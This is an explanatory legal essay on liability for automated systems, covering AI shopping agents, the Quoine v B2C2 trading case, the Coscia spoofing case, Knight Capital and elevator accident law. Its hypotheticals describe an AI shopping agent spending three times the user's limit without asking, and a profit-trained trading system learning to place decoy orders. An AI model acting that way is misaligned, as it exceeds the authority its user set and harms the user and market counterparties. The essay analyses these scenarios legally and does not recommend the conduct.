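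In 2001, Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor, proposed using the part of agency law that governs dealings with outsiders, without treating programs as persons. Samir Chopra and Laurence White (2011) developed the idea at length in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. If a program has authority to do some things and not others, a court can distinguish a user who gave bad instructions from a program that departed from good ones. Under the telephone theory, the result is the same in both cases.

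Riedl and Desai raise the main objection to treating programs as agents, which is that software cannot consent to the role or face penalties for misconduct. Kerr's approach partly answers this, since an outsider needs to know only whether the user is bound, and that doesn't depend on the program's consent. But when the user is not bound, the outsider lacks the claim it would have against a human agent.

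Making the program a legal person would let it contract in its own name. Allen and Widdison saw that it would be hard to identify that person, which might be the code, the computer that runs it or each running copy. Any of these can change during a negotiation.

### The $900 ticket

Suppose a traveler tells an AI shopping agent to buy a plane ticket for at most $300. Without asking her, the program uses her saved card to buy a non-refundable $900 ticket on the airline's website. This is the airline's ordinary fare, and no other rule gives her a right to cancel. Similar errors have happened on a smaller scale. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs.

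The table compares the likely results when the airline knew nothing about her limit and when the program sent the limit with the order.

| Rule | The airline does not know of the limit | The order includes the $300 limit |
|---|---|---|
| UETA | She owes $900 | She has a good argument under the law of mistake |
| E-SIGN | She owes $900 if the court treats the program as a tool | The same argument from mistake, and a stronger one against attribution |
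| UN Convention | It does not apply to a personal purchase | It does not apply to a personal purchase |
| Model Law without Article 8 | She owes $900 | National mistake law decides |
| Model Law with Article 8 | She owes $900 | The airline probably cannot rely on the order |
| Agency law, by analogy | She owes $900 only if the program had apparent authority | She does not owe $900 |

Under UETA, the traveler's program and the airline's booking system can form a contract that nobody reviewed. She might argue that the drafters assumed in their comments that a program would act within its parameters, and that a $900 purchase was outside her program's parameters. But the drafters made users responsible for the results of their tools, without limiting this to the results they wanted. Her right to undo errors made by an individual does not help, because she typed the correct amount and the program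 made the mistake.

That leaves the general law of mistake. In the United States, a party who alone was mistaken can usually escape a contract if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The mistaken party must also not have taken on the risk of the error. An airline that sells a seat at its normal price has no reason to suspect a mistake. It can also argue that the traveler took on the risk by letting a program buy without her approval.

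The UN Convention excludes contracts for personal, family or household purposes. Even if a company had bought the ticket from a foreign airline for a business trip, Article 12 would only stop a court from rejecting the contract because no person had reviewed it. Article 14 would not apply, since no person entered the wrong data. National law would decide any other questions about the contract.

The Model Law has no such exclusion, although a country's consumer protection law takes priority over it. Article 7 attributes the purchase to the traveler. Under Article 8, she could probably show that she did not expect the program to spend three times her limit, but she would not meet the second condition because the airline had no way to know that.

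She could then try to recover the $600 from the company that supplied the program. According to Proskauer, the terms for early AI agent devices generally denied responsibility for what the products did and required users to cover claims that arose from using them. A court might refuse to enforce such terms if the company had hidden them or they were grossly unfair. The Model Law leaves any claim against the supplier to other law.

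### Would a limit on authority change the result?

Agency law would give the traveler a defense that the statutes do not, as it did for the company whose program ordered 10,000 units. Because she set an explicit limit, the program had no actual authority to spend $900, so the airline would have to show apparent authority.

The airline often could. She gave the program her card and let it place orders, and it may have bought expensive tickets before. Her limit was a private instruction, like the one in *Kidd* that the singers had no reason to suspect. The airline would have a weaker case if the program identified itself as an AI agent, had never bought from the airline and asked to be invoiced. The airline would then know little more than that a program was using her name, which would put it in much the same position as the railcar seller in *CSX*.

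If the program fills in the booking form just as a customer would, the airline believes it is dealing with the traveler in person, so it has no belief about an agent's authority. To apply agency law, a court would have to stretch apparent authority to cover this case, and it might find it easier to treat the program as a tool.

The result changes most clearly if the airline can see the limit. Riedl and Desai criticize computer scientists for neglecting what outsiders need to know about an agent and its principal. Engineers have started to supply some of this information through protocols, described by the Future of Privacy Forum, that let a shopping program send sellers the limits of its authority. An airline that receives a $900 order marked with a $300 limit can hardly claim that it reasonably believed the program was authorized to place the order. The airline also has reason to know that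 the order is a mistake, which helps the traveler even if the court regards the program as a tool.

Such a protocol could also trigger UETA's first error rule. If both parties had agreed to use it to catch errors, and the airline's system skipped the check, the traveler could avoid the purchase without relying on general mistake law. According to the comment, this rule covers machine errors as well as human ones. Once the protocols became common, sellers would gain little by ignoring them, because the test under Article 8 is what a party could reasonably be expected to have known.

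Fairness is harder to judge when only the user can see the limit. If such a limit released the traveler, the airline would lose a sale it had no reason to question and could recover nothing from the program. The loss may be small for an airline that can resell the seat, but a manufacturer that has already made custom parts could lose much more. There is a good case for making the user bear the loss, since the user chose the program and can require it to ask before buying.

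### Putting the limit in the contract

Businesses that trade regularly can decide this for themselves. The European Law Institute, which develops proposals for law reform, is working with UNCITRAL on standard terms for them. In a working draft that the Institute has not yet approved, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, start from the rule that each party bears the legal effects of its own system's actions. They then let the parties make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", with three possible definitions:

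- an action outside the parameters or purposes stated in the parties' contract;
- an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected;
- an action that departs from the parameters or objectives set by the user.

Suppose the traveler's employer had such a contract with the airline and had set the same $300 limit in its own booking program. Under the third definition, the $900 ticket would be an unexpected outcome. If the parties had also chosen the draft's broadest exception, the employer would not be bound, even if the airline did not know about the limit. Under UETA and the Model Law, the employer would usually be bound.

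Users could abuse the third definition because they control the settings and may hold the only record of them. An employer that no longer needed a ticket might claim that the program had exceeded a limit. One version of the draft adds to the temptation by letting the user choose whether to accept or reject an unexpected purchase. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner require prompt notice of either choice, which leaves less time for speculation but does not prevent it. The first definition is safer for sellers because both sides can read the limit in the contract.

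These terms would not help someone buying a single vacation ticket, because the draft covers only business contracts. The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced model rules for AI-driven applications in consumer transactions, and the Institute also plans standard terms for consumer contracts. Until a legislature adopts such rules or a seller agrees to such terms, the traveler's best argument is that the airline knew or should have known about her limit. If only the airline's computer received it, a court will have to decide whether that counts as the airline's knowledge.

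## Whose knowledge and intent count when an algorithm trades?

To decide what a company knew when its computer made a contract, a court can look for employees who had the facts, as the judges did in *State Farm*. But trading programs make contracts within milliseconds, and often nobody at either firm knows about a trade until it is complete. A court then has to decide whose knowledge to examine, and at what time.

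### A mistake the other side knows about

The doctrine of unilateral mistake can release a party from a contract if only that party was mistaken and the other side knew of the error. In Singapore's *Digilandmall* case (2005), an online shop advertised laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854, and customers ordered hundreds. They knew the price was an error, so they could not enforce the sales.

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes two versions of the doctrine:

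- At common law, the other party must actually have known of the mistake or have deliberately ignored the obvious. The contract is then void, which means that it never existed.
- Equity is a body of rules that judges developed to soften the common law. Here it is enough that a reasonable person would have known of the mistake, but the other party must also have behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, so it stands until someone with the right to do so sets it aside.

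At common law, the mistake must also concern a term of the contract. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer, believing they were old. The sale would bind the trainer even if the farmer had noticed this mistake and kept quiet, unless the farmer also knew that the trainer thought the farmer was promising old oats.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

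Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market maker, meaning it constantly posted offers to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. A program called the Quoter placed these orders using prices copied from other exchanges. Quoine's chief technology officer estimated that these orders made up about 98% of market making on the exchange.

B2C2, an English company, was a smaller market maker there. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading software. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It would have stopped if there were too few orders, so Boonen gave it a fallback price. He first set a very high figure for selling ether, a cryptocurrency, then lowered it to 50 bitcoin per ether and finally to 10. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04.

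On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its Quoter program. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders, but Quoine's staff received no warning because such alerts were off. Over the next six days, the exchange's orders to trade ether for bitcoin dwindled.

The trading firm Pulsar and a Mr. Tomita, both customers of Quoine, had borrowed ether from the exchange. On the night of April 19, Quoine's software valued their positions using the few orders that were left and calculated that they might be unable to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Soon it was buying from B2C2, whose orders were at Boonen's fallback price because of the shortage of orders.

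B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. The appeal judgment lists 13 trades, at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, while the trial judgment lists seven with the same totals. The Law Society Gazette compares the exchange to getting $3.7 million for less than $15,000. Most of the bitcoin was not in the customers' accounts. Quoine had not programmed the software to check the balance, so it sold some 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which owned about 13.5.

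At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen e-mailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine canceled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's conditions that made a filled order irreversible. Quoine replied that a risk statement on its website let it cancel trades at an "aberrant value". Quoine had uploaded the statement without telling users that their contract had changed, so the judges refused to treat it as part of the contract, much as the English judges in *Thornton* had excluded the conditions on the pillar.

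Quoine's main remaining defense was unilateral mistake. Its two customers had never imagined paying 250 times the market price, and Quoine argued that B2C2 must have known this. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

### The programmer's state of mind

At the trial, Quoine proposed that the judge imagine the parties meeting face to face on a trading floor and ask what they would have known. It also proposed treating the programs as the parties' legal agents, as Chopra and White had suggested, and looking at what the programmer knew when writing the software.

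In the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Judge Simon Thorley called the imaginary meeting "wholly artificial", since everyone had chosen to trade without human involvement. He also did not accept that the programs were agents, and compared them to a kitchen blender that saves a cook from mixing by hand. If a court needs to know the intent behind a blender's use, it asks the cook who put in the ingredients and switched it on. But the person who switches on trading software may know little about what it will do, so Thorley looked to the programmer instead, as Quoine had argued, though without treating the programs as agents.

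Quoine appealed, and four of the five appeal judges approved this approach but extended the period. They said a court should consider what the programmer, or the person running the program, knew at any time from the programming until the contract was formed. Otherwise a firm could discover that its program was profiting from other people's errors, leave it running and still plead ignorance.

The extension partly answered a criticism of the trial decision. *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess* (Low and Mik, 2019) had objected that no programmer can know about a mistake that has not yet happened, so the doctrine would almost never apply to automated trading. The majority replied that the programmer had to foresee only a type of mistake. It asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage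 of that.

The judges found that he had not. Boonen wanted the software to keep running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He thought trades at the fallback price were unlikely and had not considered customers who traded with borrowed funds. His e-mail did not help Quoine, because it showed only what he knew after the trades. The judges also thought he would hardly have reported the breakdown if he had planned to exploit it.

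The majority also had a separate reason for rejecting the defense at common law. Both programs had worked as designed and had produced the price. The customers' real mistake was to assume that the exchange would not fail. Like the trainer's belief about the oats, this assumption concerned the circumstances of the contract, not its terms.

B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract but lost its claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it. Thorley had already declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, whose price had risen sharply since the trades, and had left damages for a later hearing.

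The majority's test is strict, but its wording varies. One passage requires the programmer to know that the offer would "only ever" attract a mistaken party. The next requires only that the programmer contemplated, or should have contemplated, that a mistake might arise, and designed the program to exploit it. The difference could matter in a closer case. Boonen knew that an error could cause an empty order book, but he could also imagine innocent causes, and one innocent cause is enough to defeat the claim under the first wording. Both versions favor programmers who do not think hard about why anyone would accept an extreme price.

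### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term and that Quoine had no remedy at common law. But he thought equity could provide one if judges asked instead what any reasonable trader would have thought, knowing the circumstances in which the trades took place. In his view, such a trader would have concluded that a computer system had broken down, and B2C2 said so as soon as a person looked at the trades. He considered it unconscionable in itself for B2C2 to keep the money after that.

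Mance objected to judging a trade from the perspective of someone who had written the program months earlier. A court in an ordinary dispute about a mistaken price considers market conditions at the time, because a strange price may have a real explanation. Boonen had set the fallback price for "unfathomable" market events, and no such event had occurred. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", meaning that traders who use them do not agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

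Quoine's carelessness did not change the dissenting judge's view. He reasoned that a mouse eating through a cable could have caused the same thing, and that people who make mistakes are often at fault. The majority gave more weight to the parties' agreement to trade through programs without reserving a right to review the results, and considered it too late for a court to add that right.

A comparison with *Digilandmall* supports Mance. In that case a computer displayed the wrong price and human buyers noticed, so the shop did not have to honour the sales. Low and Mik ask what would happen if a person made the error and a program accepted the offer. Under a test based on the programmer's knowledge, the person would usually be bound by the contract. A firm could therefore improve its legal position by removing the employee who might have noticed the mistake.

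The majority's rule offers certainty, which matters because programs can quickly resell what they buy. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance noted that nobody had argued that those sales were a reason to refuse relief, and that equity can protect innocent buyers. A market maker might still lose money if a court undid its purchase but left its resale in place. Mance's question is also easier to answer at 250 times the market price than at twice the market price, when a reasonable trader might suspect an error without being sure.

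Lord Hodge, another senior British judge, doubted that equity could be extended to autonomous computer trading, according to the Law Society Gazette. The majority suggested that a fundamental redesign of the law would be up to the legislature. Meanwhile, exchanges can protect themselves by contract. Other platforms already reserved the right to reverse abnormal trades, and Quoine added such a clause in September 2017.

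### When nobody chose the response

All the judges stressed that the programs were deterministic. The Singapore Court of Appeal defined this as always producing the same output from the same input, and added that B2C2's software could not develop its own responses. The majority's test depends on determinism, because the court starts with the output, traces it to an instruction and asks why the programmer wrote that instruction. In B2C2's case, the output was a price of 10 bitcoin, the instruction was a line of code containing that number, and Boonen could explain in court why he had chosen it.

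This method fails when a program has learned its behavior from data. Its developer chose the training method and the goal but not the price it offers on a particular night, so there may be no line of code to ask the developer about. The problem remains even without randomness. An engineer can set a trained model to give the same answer every time, which would satisfy the first part of the court's definition even though nobody chose that answer. The second part, whether the program can develop its own responses, is closer to what the test requires.

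Thorley did not decide how the law should treat such systems. He expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". He also quoted Lord Briggs, a UK Supreme Court judge, who wrote in a 2018 patent case that courts were used to identifying the governing mind of a company and would no doubt manage to do the same for robots. Neither judge explained how. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's doctrine, calls this a gap and proposes reforms.

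Courts could examine what the person running the system knew, since the majority mentioned that person alongside the programmer. This would suit AI agents better, because the developer of a general model may have millions of users and know nothing about any of their trades. A user who noticed that an AI agent kept buying from sellers who had mistyped their prices, and let it continue, would have the necessary knowledge. But a user who never checked would not have actual knowledge, and the party who made the mistake would have to rely on what a reasonable user would have noticed. Mance's test avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on how the program produced its price.

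The two approaches also differ for the traveler whose program sends an airline a $900 order marked with a $300 limit. Mance would ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the order. The majority would ask what the people who built and ran the booking system knew and intended. If they knew that orders arrived with spending limits and had designed the system to ignore them, the traveler would have a good case. Her case would be weaker if the limit arrived in a data field they had never heard of.

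### Proving intent from a program's design

Criminal courts face a similar problem with offenses that require intent, such as spoofing. A spoofer places large orders that other traders can see, so that demand or supply appears to be rising, and cancels them once the price has moved. Congress banned the practice in 2010, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Cancellation alone is not an offense, and high-frequency traders reportedly cancel 98% of their orders.

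The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a decision of a federal appeals court in Chicago, concerned a trader who had commissioned two programs for dealing in commodities. One sequence in copper futures went as follows, with prices in the exchange's units:

1. Coscia's software offered to sell five contracts at 32,755, slightly above the market price.
2. It placed large buy orders at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750. Demand seemed to be growing, and the five contracts sold.
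3. It placed an order to buy five contracts at 32,750, together with sell orders for 184 contracts at 32,770 and then 32,765. Supply now seemed plentiful, the price fell, and the small order went through.
4. It canceled the large orders.

The whole sequence took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia's software repeated it tens of thousands of times over ten weeks in 2011, and he made $1.4 million.

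Coscia had not placed or canceled each order himself, so prosecutors used the software's design to show his intent. The software canceled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as the small order was complete. It also canceled them if another trader began to accept one, which is hard to explain if the aim was to trade. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". Trading records also supported this account, since 35.61% of the small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange led to trades, compared with 0.08% of the large ones.

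When regulators had asked Coscia why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he maintained that the orders were real and that anyone could have accepted them. The appeals court distinguished them from lawful conditional orders, such as an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. A trader who gives that instruction wants to sell if the price is reached, whereas Coscia intended from the start to cancel. The court upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence.

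Park had understood the purpose to be getting "a reaction from the other algorithms". Targeting algorithms might have been a defense to fraud under the old English rule that nobody can deceive a machine. But the firms behind those algorithms testified about their losses, and the jury convicted Coscia of commodities fraud as well.

In both *Coscia* and *Quoine*, judges treated a program's design as evidence of a person's purpose. The results differed largely because the fallback price in *Quoine* had an obvious innocent use, while the rule in *Coscia*, which withdrew an offer when someone started to accept it, had almost none. The cases also differ on whose purpose matters. The jury had to decide what Coscia intended, although Park wrote the code. The Singapore court focused on the programmer, which caused no trouble because Boonen was both the programmer and a director of B2C2. If B2C2 had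 hired a contractor like Park, a court would have had to decide whether to examine the contractor or the client. The client seems the better choice because it decides what the program is for.

Suppose instead that a firm trains a system to maximize profit, and the system learns to place large orders and cancel them. No one asked for decoy orders, and no programmer can testify to designing them. The trading records would look like Coscia's, but they would show how the system behaved rather than what anyone intended when it placed the orders. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the firm had seen the pattern and kept the system running. Hacking laws that require intent raise the same difficulty for AI agents.

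### Duties that do not depend on anyone's state of mind

Regulators can avoid these questions by requiring precautions. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, they must establish, document and maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. The controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be erroneous or duplicates.

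Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, was the first firm penalized under the rule. On August 1, 2012, the New York Stock Exchange introduced a new program for small investors' orders. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* reports that some of these orders triggered a known defect in Knight's software for sending orders to exchanges. The software could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

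Knight sent millions of erroneous orders. By the time it stopped them, it had made net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Courthouse News reported that Knight lost more than $460 million on these unwanted positions. The SEC (2013) found that the firm had lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed those it had, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case.

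Nobody at Knight wanted these trades, and the SEC did not have to show that anyone did, because a case under the rule concerns the quality of the firm's controls. Some people knew of the defect, which made Knight look worse, but the firm could have broken the rule even if nobody had known. However, a firm with reasonable controls might not violate the rule even if an error slips through.

The European Union imposes similar duties in article 17 of its second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied since January 2018. Firms that trade by algorithm must have effective controls to keep their systems resilient, enforce trading limits and prevent erroneous orders or other behavior that could disrupt the market. They must test and monitor the systems and notify their regulator that they use them. The regulator can demand details of the trading strategy and the limits.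 More detailed rules require a "kill" function that can cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders at once.

MiFID II also requires exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply and, in exceptional cases, to cancel or correct trades, the power Quoine claimed. A 2024 amendment added emergencies as grounds for halting trading, and member states had until September 2025 to adopt it. These rules cover securities and derivatives, but not ordinary trading in bitcoin and ether. For that, the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation requires trading platforms to be able to reject orders that are clearly erroneous or exceed preset price limits. It has applied to platforms since the end of 2024, with a transition period for existing businesses that could last until July 1, 2026.

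The table compares what each approach requires as proof.

| Approach | Whose state of mind matters | What someone must prove | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral mistake, *Quoine* majority | The programmer or the person running the program | Knowledge of the type of mistake, at some time before the contract | The contract is void or voidable |
| Unilateral mistake, Lord Mance | A reasonable trader who knows the circumstances | That the trade could only result from a fundamental error | The contract is voidable |
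| Ban on spoofing | The trader | Intent to cancel when placing the order, beyond reasonable doubt | Prison or a fine |
| Market access rule | Nobody's | Controls that were not reasonably designed, or that the firm did not maintain | A regulatory penalty |
| MiFID II, article 17 | Nobody's | Ineffective controls, or inadequate testing or monitoring | A regulatory penalty |

The duties in the last two rows are the easiest to apply to a system that learns. A price limit blocks an extreme order whether a programmer chose the price or a model produced it, and a regulator can inspect the limit without asking why the model behaved as it did. The Singapore International Commercial Court's judgment lists precautions that Quoine had not taken, including an alert when the Quoter failed, a block on abnormal prices and a halt when the order book was empty. Thorley thought Quoine would probably have avoided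 liability altogether if it had taken precautions like these.

A penalty paid to a regulator does not compensate the counterparty to a bad trade or decide whether the trade stands. If a firm's controls fail and its counterparty refuses to return the money, the firm still needs a contract term that allows cancellation, or proof of what someone on the counterparty's side knew.

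## Who answered for elevator accidents once the operator was gone?

When a machine injures someone, a court has to find somebody who owes the injured person compensation, because it can't undo an injury the way it can cancel a trade. Elevator accident cases show how courts did this before and after elevators lost their human operators.

### When an employee drove the car

Henn writes in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* that early elevator operators worked the doors and brought each car level with the floor by hand, and sometimes made mistakes. If a late passenger jumped for a departing car and fell across the threshold, the operator might not be able to stop in time.

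The building owner, as the operator's employer, usually paid for the operator's carelessness. Some owners instead hired a contractor to run the elevators, as Joseph Asch did at his nine-story building in New York, where clothing manufacturers rented space. In December 1905, Frances Sciolaro, a pieceworker, was leaving the car at the ground floor after the operator had stepped out into the hall. The car started upward and crushed her against the top of the door frame.

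In *Sciolaro v. Asch* (1910), Sciolaro won even though nobody could explain why the car had moved and she could not show any defect. The jury could blame the operator for leaving before his passengers were out. Asch, the owner, objected that the contractor was responsible for running the elevator. Judge Werner replied that an owner who controls the elevators must see that they run with reasonable care, and cannot contract out of that duty. Lawyers call such a duty nondelegable, meaning that the owner may hire someone else to do the work but is still liable if that person does it carelessly.

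### Was the owner a common carrier?

Injured passengers and owners also disputed how careful the owner had to be. Passengers argued that the owner was a common carrier, a business that carries the public and owes passengers more than ordinary care. The California Supreme Court's *Gomez v. Superior Court* (2005) traces this higher duty to an English rule that made carriers of goods liable for almost any loss. American courts adapted the rule for stagecoach passengers in the 1830s. Carriers did not have to guarantee passengers' safety, but they had to protect them as far as human care and foresight could.

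California applied this standard to elevators early. In December 1878, a customer was riding the hydraulic elevator in a San Francisco store when it fell from the third floor to the basement and broke his leg. In *Treadwell v. Whittier* (1889), Justice Thornton reasoned that passengers cannot help themselves if the machinery gives way, so the owners were liable for even slight neglect. They had to inspect the machinery using the best tests that were reasonably practicable.

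The store owners could not blame the company that had built the elevator, either. At that time, passengers had no claim against a manufacturer unless they had a contract with it, so if the owners did not answer for the manufacturer's carelessness, nobody would. Thornton therefore called the manufacturer the owners' "agent or servant", although it was an independent business that had sold them a machine.

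In 1901, three other state courts considered whether elevator owners were carriers and gave different answers. In Illinois, *Warren Springer v. Samuel Ford* (1901) held that an owner who ran an elevator for tenants was a carrier for hire and owed the highest duty of care.

In the Massachusetts case *Seaver v. Bradley* (1901), the plaintiff relied on a statute about "common carriers of passengers". Chief Justice Holmes held that the statute did not cover the owner of an office building, because a common carrier has to serve anyone who asks and this owner could have refused the plaintiff a ride. But Holmes stressed that he was deciding only what the words of the statute meant, which left the standard of care open. He mentioned decisions that held elevator owners to a railroad's level of care, and he did not say they were wrong.

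In *Griffen v. Manice* (1901), New York's highest court declined to hold the owner of a building with an elevator to the utmost care required of a railroad. Judge Cullen reasoned that the owner charged no fare, and that owners owed only reasonable care for boilers and electric wiring, which were dangerous too. He argued that utmost care would require the newest equipment and the most skillful operators, even in a small building with little traffic, and that anyone who wanted more protection could take the stairs. Judge Bartlett dissented on this point. He thought that owners who could not rent out tall buildings without elevators should owe the millions who rode in them the same care as a railroad.

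Louisiana courts accepted that an elevator owner might not be a common carrier, since the owner need not serve the public, but still held the owner to a carrier's standard of care. Commercial Lease Law Insider's *Owner Owes Duty of Extraordinary Care* reports a similar ruling from Georgia.

### Inferring carelessness from the accident

A high standard of care does little to help a plaintiff who cannot find out what went wrong. In December 1898, Walter Griffen, an insurance company's secretary, took an elevator down from the eighth story of a New York office building. It descended too fast, passed the basement and struck the bumpers at the bottom of the shaft. Iron counterweights then fell through the roof of the car and killed him. Anna Griffen, who sued on behalf of his estate, could not identify what had failed.

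She relied on *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Under this doctrine, a jury may infer carelessness from the accident and its circumstances if two conditions hold:

- Such an accident does not ordinarily happen when people take proper care.
- The defendant controlled the thing that caused it, and so is better placed to explain it.

Cullen illustrated the first condition with two earlier cases. A court allowed an inference of negligence when a building fell into the street, because buildings do not ordinarily collapse without neglect. The court refused that inference when a flywheel burst and killed a man in a saloon across the street, because flywheels often burst for reasons science could not discover. Cullen treated the falling counterweights like the falling building, and four of the other six judges agreed. But the trial judge had told the jury to demand the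 utmost care, so the court ordered a new trial.

This time the owner offered evidence. In *Griffen v. Manice*, Justice McLaughlin (1902) recounts that the elevator had two safety devices, either of which should have cut the power. Both worked, but the power stayed on. The installer, two insurance companies and the city all inspected the elevator, and one of them had found it in good order only hours before the accident. No witness could explain what went wrong. The jury sided with Anna Griffen again, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, and the appeal judges upheld that decision three to two.

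*Res ipsa loquitur* allowed the plaintiff's case to go to a jury, but it was not enough for her to win once the owner had proved reasonable care. She might have done better under California's standard, although Thornton also excused owners for flaws that the best practicable tests would miss.

### The passenger presses the button

Manufacturers offered automatic elevators from 1900, but Henn reports that people would walk in, see no operator and walk out. In 1945, a strike by New York's operators kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs, and building owners demanded a change. The industry advertised with pictures of children and grandmothers riding alone, and added recorded voices and a large red stop button. Automatic elevators took more than 50 years to become common, so courts considered them one case at a time.

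In an early case, a court blamed the passenger. A visitor to a Louisiana hospital rode down alone after a nurse had shown her which button to press. She tried to get out at the first floor while the car was still moving, and it crushed her. She argued that the hospital should have employed an operator. Justice Sommerville (1917), in *Ross v. Sisters of Charity of Incarnate Word*, answered that a child could have worked the elevator safely, and that if she had pressed the wrong button, the fault was "entirely her own". She lost even though the hospital owed her the highest degree of care.

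Automation helped the injured person's case in *Haag v. Harris* (1935), decided by the California Supreme Court. A guest at an apartment building fell into the elevator shaft after opening a door that a lock should have kept shut while the car was at another floor. The court held that the jury should have heard about *res ipsa loquitur*, since the owners controlled the elevator and the guest could not explain the failure. It distinguished an earlier case in which the injured man had apparently taken hold of a freight elevator's starting lever. Because he was operating the elevator himself, the owner did not have full control.

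With no operator's conduct to examine, courts looked at the condition of the equipment. In New York, *Lyon v. Queensboro Corp*, a case about a nine-year-old, required the owner of an automatic elevator to take reasonable care of its doors, gates and shaft. This approach was less useful when the equipment worked normally. In Georgia's *Darlington Corp. v. Pinch* (1966), an elevator door knocked down an elderly woman who had used the elevator for some 12 years. She testified that it "operated just like it usually did". Judge Eberhardt refused to infer carelessness because mechanical devices can injure people without anyone's neglect, and the woman recovered nothing. If an operator had shut the door, a jury could at least have considered whether the operator had looked.

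### Owner, maintenance company and manufacturer

Most building owners know little about elevators and pay a specialist to maintain them. In November 1962, a couple were riding down in a Manhattan apartment house when the car sped up. The husband pressed the stop switch, but it did nothing, and the car hit the bottom of the shaft. A coil in the motor had short-circuited, and the speed governor, which should have slowed the car, had failed too. A city inspection that summer had led to an order to repair the governor. The owner had forwarded the order to its maintenance company, Herk.

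Herk argued that nobody could have seen the fault in the coil and that the trade normally inspected coils by eye. In *Mallor v. Wolk Properties, Inc.* (1969), Justice Fein replied that a meter would have revealed the fault and that an industry's customs do not determine reasonable care. He held both Herk and the owner liable, but refused to make Herk reimburse the owner, because the owner had known of the defect and should have made sure Herk repaired it.

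In *Rogers v. Dorchester Associates*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1973, an automatic elevator door struck a 71-year-old tenant and fractured her pelvis. The door's rubber edge was supposed to make it retract at a touch, but a neighbor testified that the door had failed to retract many times in the previous six months. The tenant won $80,000 against the owner, the building's manager and Otis, which maintained the elevator. She could collect from the owner because its duty was nondelegable. But Otis had to reimburse the owner, because Otis had agreed to do all the maintenance and the owner's only fault was what Otis had done or failed to do.

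Later New York decisions show how much can depend on dates, notice and the wording of a contract:

- In *Karian v G & L Realty, LLC*, a maintenance company escaped liability because its contract had ended nearly a month before the accident.
- In *Levine v City of New York*, the city was not liable for a courthouse elevator whose doors allegedly closed too fast, because nobody had complained about that fault before.
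- New York Appellate Digest's *Res Ipsa Loquitur Doctrine Can Apply to an Elevator Maintenance Company* reports that such a company may be liable for an elevator that stops out of line with the floor, even without proof that it had notice.
- New York Appellate Digest's *The Elevator Company, by Contract, Had Complete Responsibility for Elevator Maintenance* (2021) describes a door that pinned a woman by the shoulder while the elevator descended. The court dismissed her claim against the owner and manager because the maintenance company had taken on the whole job.

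The last decision fits awkwardly with a nondelegable duty, under which the owner would pay first and then recover the money from the contractor. English law openly lets owners rely on experts. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), a lift fell after engineers had repaired it carelessly. The landlord had a monthly maintenance agreement, and an insurer occasionally inspected the lift, according to LawTeacher's *Haseldine v C.A. Daw* (2021). The Court of Appeal held the engineers liable but not the landlord, who could not have been expected to check their work. The statutory rule quoted in Nearly Legal's *Shut that undemised door* (2012) similarly protects occupiers who acted reasonably in using a contractor and took reasonable steps to check that the contractor was competent and had done the work properly.

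American courts later stopped requiring a contract between the manufacturer and the injured person, which removed Thornton's reason for calling the manufacturer an agent. Lawyers now tend to sue everyone involved. In a Los Angeles case ruled on by Judge Whitaker (2022), a hotel guest brought claims for negligence, unsafe premises, a defective product and breach of a carrier's duty, and the hotel sought reimbursement from Otis.

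### California's rule today

Section 2100 of California's Civil Code requires a "carrier of persons for reward" to use the utmost care and diligence. An elevator owner can be such a carrier without charging a fare. Bove (2017), in *Elevators and escalators*, cites a case in which a woman slipped on a freshly polished elevator floor while looking for an apartment. She paid nothing, but the owner's chance of gaining a tenant counted as a reward.

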